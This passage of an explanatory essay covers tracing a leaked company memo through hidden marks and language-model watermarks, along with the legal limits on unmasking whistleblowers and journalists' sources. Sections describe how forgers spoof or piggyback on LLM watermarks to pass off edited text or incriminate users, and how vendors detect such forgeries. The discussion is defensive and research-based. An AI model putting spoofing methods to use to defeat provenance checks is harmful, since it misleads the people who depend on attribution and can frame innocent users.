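If copy 417 says "The Leeds office will now close" and somebody changes "now" to "not" before posting it, the memo announces the opposite, but a tag hidden in its spaces is still valid.

Raz and colleagues compute the tag or signature only from the file's label, so the same payload would be equally valid in a text about something else. A valid signature therefore shows that the firm issued a mark for this file, but not that the firm wrote the sentences around the mark.

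The firm could bind the mark to the content by signing a hash of the memo's text, calculated before it adds the mark. The verifier would hash the leaked text in the same way, and changing "now" to "not" would make the signature invalid. Correcting a typo or leaving out a paragraph would also invalidate it. A valid signature would prove that the text is unaltered, but the firm could no longer trace most leaks, because few leaked texts are complete and unedited.

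A more forgiving scheme includes the hash in the payload but uses it only to identify the original. The firm produces its stored version of copy 417, the verifier confirms that its hash matches the signed one, and anyone can compare that version with the leaked text. A four-byte hash is too short for this, because a computer could find another text with the same hash after about four billion attempts. A full 32-byte hash would lengthen the signed payload from 70 to 98 bytes, which still fits into the memo's spaces.

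Watermarks in word choice have the same weakness. A forger can edit marked text and rely on the genuine mark to survive the changes, which researchers call piggyback spoofing. Anthropic similarly warns that people may modify marked text or combine it with other material after Claude has processed it.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, put two presence watermarks into the same text. The first makes its green lists from only the preceding token, so an edit does little damage. The second uses all the preceding text, so an edit changes every green list that follows. The detector reports the text as intact if both watermarks score high, and as tampered with if only the first does.

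The program standardises spaces and look-alike letters before it hashes the text, so ordinary copying doesn't count as tampering. In tests on the first 300 tokens of each text, with false alarms limited to 1%, the design beat the best single watermark at detecting tampering by more than 66 percentage points.

Tamper detection would work less well for some leaks. If somebody changes a date in the last of the memo's ten paragraphs, about nine tenths of the sensitive watermark is undamaged, and the detector may report the memo as intact. If a newspaper accurately quotes only the fifth and sixth paragraphs, the detector would probably report tampering because the preceding text is missing.

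Other watermarks are designed to react to changes in meaning. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) explains that standard models of sentence meaning often miss a large change caused by a few words, and describes a way to train such a model to react to edits that distort the meaning and ignore harmless ones. *DualGuard* (2025) uses two watermark signals that agree in harmless text and diverge where somebody has inserted malicious content. It would probably not classify a false closing date as malicious.

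The firm would benefit most from recovering the original wording. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* describes a design whose detector recovers the passage the marked text came from. A verifier could then see that someone had changed "now" to "not" and decide whether the firm was responsible for the sentence. The proof covers substitutions but not insertions or deletions, so it would not apply if a leaker added "not" to a sentence.

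### Imitating a mark without the key

Nobody can feasibly guess a valid 128-bit tag, so imitation mainly threatens watermarks in word choice. Someone who collects enough watermarked output can learn part of the pattern without seeing the key. *TANGO* (2026) describes this attack as practical and notes that a model trained on watermarked text can learn to produce the watermark itself.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues point out in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) that if a watermark carries customer identifiers, a forger could imitate it to incriminate a particular user. The forger would probably need a lot of text with that customer's identifier, so a company that publishes thousands of marked pages is more exposed than someone who has received a single memo.

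They also found that the imitations leave traces. A forger can learn which words are green after a particular word combination only if that combination occurs in the collected text, and learns this best for common combinations. In a forged text, green words therefore tend to follow combinations that occur often in the collected text. The genuine program uses the key after every combination, so its text doesn't show this pattern.

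To test for this, the vendor scores each token by how common its combination is and calculates the correlation S between these scores and whether each token is green. In the simplest case, S × √T follows a standard normal distribution for a genuine text of T tokens. In an 800-token text, a correlation of 0.1 gives 2.8, which would happen by chance in about one in 200 genuine texts. In a 3,000-token text, the same correlation gives 5.5, far beyond what chance would explain.

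Predictable phrases complicate the test because they leave the model little choice of words, which weakens even a genuine watermark. In a second version of the test, the vendor has its own model continue the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text, then compares the correlations in the two texts.

The tests worked against every learned imitation that Gloaguen and colleagues tried, when the text was long enough. They don't help if the key has leaked, because a forger with the key produces the same pattern as the genuine program. They are also designed to detect learned imitations, not genuine text in which somebody has changed a few words.

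A vendor can make imitation harder by basing each green list on more of the preceding tokens, since a forger then has to learn many more combinations. But each edit to the text then damages more of the watermark. *TANGO* cites a survey that lists robust and unforgeable public attribution as an open problem in watermarking.

A false match can occur without a forger. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* points out that most guarantees against false alarms assume the writer has not seen any watermarked text. Those guarantees don't cover someone who reads a chatbot's watermarked answer and thoroughly rewrites it, and the rewritten text may still match the key.

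### Comparing the detector with a complete record

Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, define a correct match using an imaginary ledger of every prompt and answer. A fixed rule determines from the ledger which texts belong to the model's provider. A watermark is faithful if nobody with ordinary access to the model and the detector can feasibly find a text on which the detector and the rule give different results.

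A rule that accepted everything in the ledger would accept a page of *The Hobbit* that a user had asked the model to copy, although the provider has no claim to that page. Song and Shahabi therefore require the rule to reject any text that somebody chose in advance, even if a user tries to plant it in the ledger.

If a firm's software adds character marks to every chatbot answer, it would put a valid tag on text that an employee had written and asked the chatbot to repeat. A watermark in word choice is less vulnerable to this, because copying word for word leaves almost no choices in which to embed the mark.

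Song and Shahabi show that a faithful watermark is possible for an artificial model that produces random bits. For ordinary language models, the scheme they examine can still give false positives. Its detector has to tolerate errors that occur when the model embeds the mark in predictable text. These errors don't occur where the model had a completely free choice, so a forger can use the spare tolerance there to change more of the text than the rule allows.

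A real ledger would settle many disputes, but an AI vendor has good reasons not to keep one. It would contain users' private conversations, create duties under data protection law and conflict with promises not to retain customers' data. The firm can keep a ledger much more easily, because its ledger consists of 1,000 versions of its own memo. If it gives an outside lawyer a dated list of the versions' hashes before sending out the memo, it can later show that it didn't invent copy 417 after the leak.

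That matters because the firm both makes the accusation and holds the key. An accused employee can reasonably ask whether someone in IT added the mark to the evidence. Jiang and colleagues argue in their paper on CredID that privately run watermarks lack legal validity because the public can't authenticate them. An independent expert should therefore extract the mark from a preserved copy of the forum post, and the employee's side should be able to repeat the test.

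### From copy 417 to a person

If the firm has ruled out coincidence and forgery, it knows that the leaked text comes from copy 417, which it sent to one director's account. But the director may have forwarded or printed it, and an assistant or a thief may have had access to the mailbox. The one-in-a-billion error rate doesn't cover these possibilities.

In the Tesla case, if someone had leaked the email that the general counsel forwarded, it would have pointed to the general counsel. In Alberta, the invented names led to the Republican Party of Alberta, although another group had used the party's copy of the voter list.

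Logs can narrow the possibilities. Mail records show whether the director forwarded the memo, and login records show whether somebody opened the mailbox from an unfamiliar device. Print and download records show who made further copies. The director and the assistant can explain who normally reads the mailbox and where they were at the time. The firm should examine a few other recipients' logs in the same way, because searching only one person's records will often turn up something that looks suspicious.

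The Reality Winner case shows how such evidence fits together. In 2017, Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, sent the news site The Intercept a classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The published scans contained faint yellow dots, which many colour printers add to every page. The dots encoded the printer's serial number and the time of printing.

The FBI's affidavit describes an internal audit and doesn't mention the dots. The audit found that six people had printed the report and that only Winner had exchanged emails with the news site from a work computer. The emails were about a podcast and dated from March, before the report existed. They drew attention to the right person but weren't evidence of the leak. According to the affidavit, Winner then admitted to agents that she had printed the report and mailed it to the news site.

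The dots could have identified the printer and the time of printing, and the print log could have identified the account used, but neither could have shown who put the pages in an envelope.

### When there is no mark

A leaked text without a readable mark doesn't clear anyone. If all 1,000 copies had the same kind of mark, its absence is equally likely whichever recipient leaked the memo. Ordinary forum software can destroy character marks, so a missing mark isn't a sign of deliberate removal either.

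Anthropic similarly warns that its own watermark may be missing from text that is short, heavily edited, or written by an older model before Anthropic added watermarks.

A missing mark can still be evidence that the leak came from an unmarked version, such as an early draft. How strong this evidence is depends on how often marks survive. Suppose the firm initially considers a marked copy and the draft equally likely. If 80% of marks would survive the route to the forum, the absence of a mark raises the probability of the draft to

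1 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 83%.

If a chatbot appears to have rewritten the text, and only 10% of marks would survive the rewriting, the probability rises only from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

### Confidentiality, whistleblowers and journalists' sources

The firm has legitimate reasons to trace the memo. Employees in Leeds should hear about the closure from their employer before they read about it on a forum, and other documents contain customers' personal data or trade secrets. A reliable mark can also protect innocent recipients, because the firm has less reason to search 1,000 mailboxes if the mark points to one copy.

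Raz and colleagues add that marks can deter insiders, because an employee who knows about them runs a greater risk by uploading a document.

The deterrent also affects people who want to expose wrongdoing. A mark works equally well against an employee who sells the memo to a competitor and one who gives it to a reporter to show that the firm skipped a legally required consultation. In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing, but it sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for reporting internally. An ordinary leak about office closures would often fall outside the Act.

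The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive prohibits retaliation. If a protected whistleblower suffers a disadvantage at work, the employer has to prove that it had a reason other than the whistleblowing. A hidden identifier could weaken the employer's defense, because a record that the employer looked up who received the leaked copy would show that it knew who the whistleblower was.

Journalists' sources have further protection, which a mark can bypass. In *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (1996), a company had obtained a court order requiring a journalist to name the source of leaked financial plans. The European Court of Human Rights recognised the company's interest in unmasking a disloyal employee but ruled that the order violated the journalist's freedom of expression. If the leaked document contains a mark, a company might learn the source's name without asking the journalist or a court. A newspaper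 that prints long passages to prove a document is genuine may unknowingly expose its source.

AI vendors could create this risk on a much larger scale if they put a customer number into every answer. A user who had a chatbot improve an anonymous complaint would then submit it with a hidden identifier. Anthropic's watermark avoids this because it does not encode the user's identity.

### Telling employees about the marks

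Secret marks are also a form of workplace monitoring. European human rights law allows some covert monitoring but expects employers to justify it. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of an employee's privacy after his employer read his messages. One reason was that the national courts had not established whether the employer had warned him beforehand.

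In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted hidden cameras at supermarket checkouts. The employer had a reasonable suspicion of serious theft, and the filming lasted only ten days.

Both cases suggest that marking a few confidential memos during a leak investigation would be easier to defend than secretly marking every email for years, though neither involved marked documents.

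The firm has little reason to keep its use of marks secret. Marks can deter only employees who know about them, and the firm can announce that it marks confidential documents without revealing its key or where the marks are. Some leakers would then take more care, so the firm would fail to trace some leaks it could otherwise have traced.

The firm could also give an outside lawyer the list that matches copy numbers to recipients. Investigators would extract the copy number from the leaked text, and the lawyer would release the name only after checking that the leak was not a protected disclosure. A manager who just wanted to know who had talked to the press would get only the copy number.
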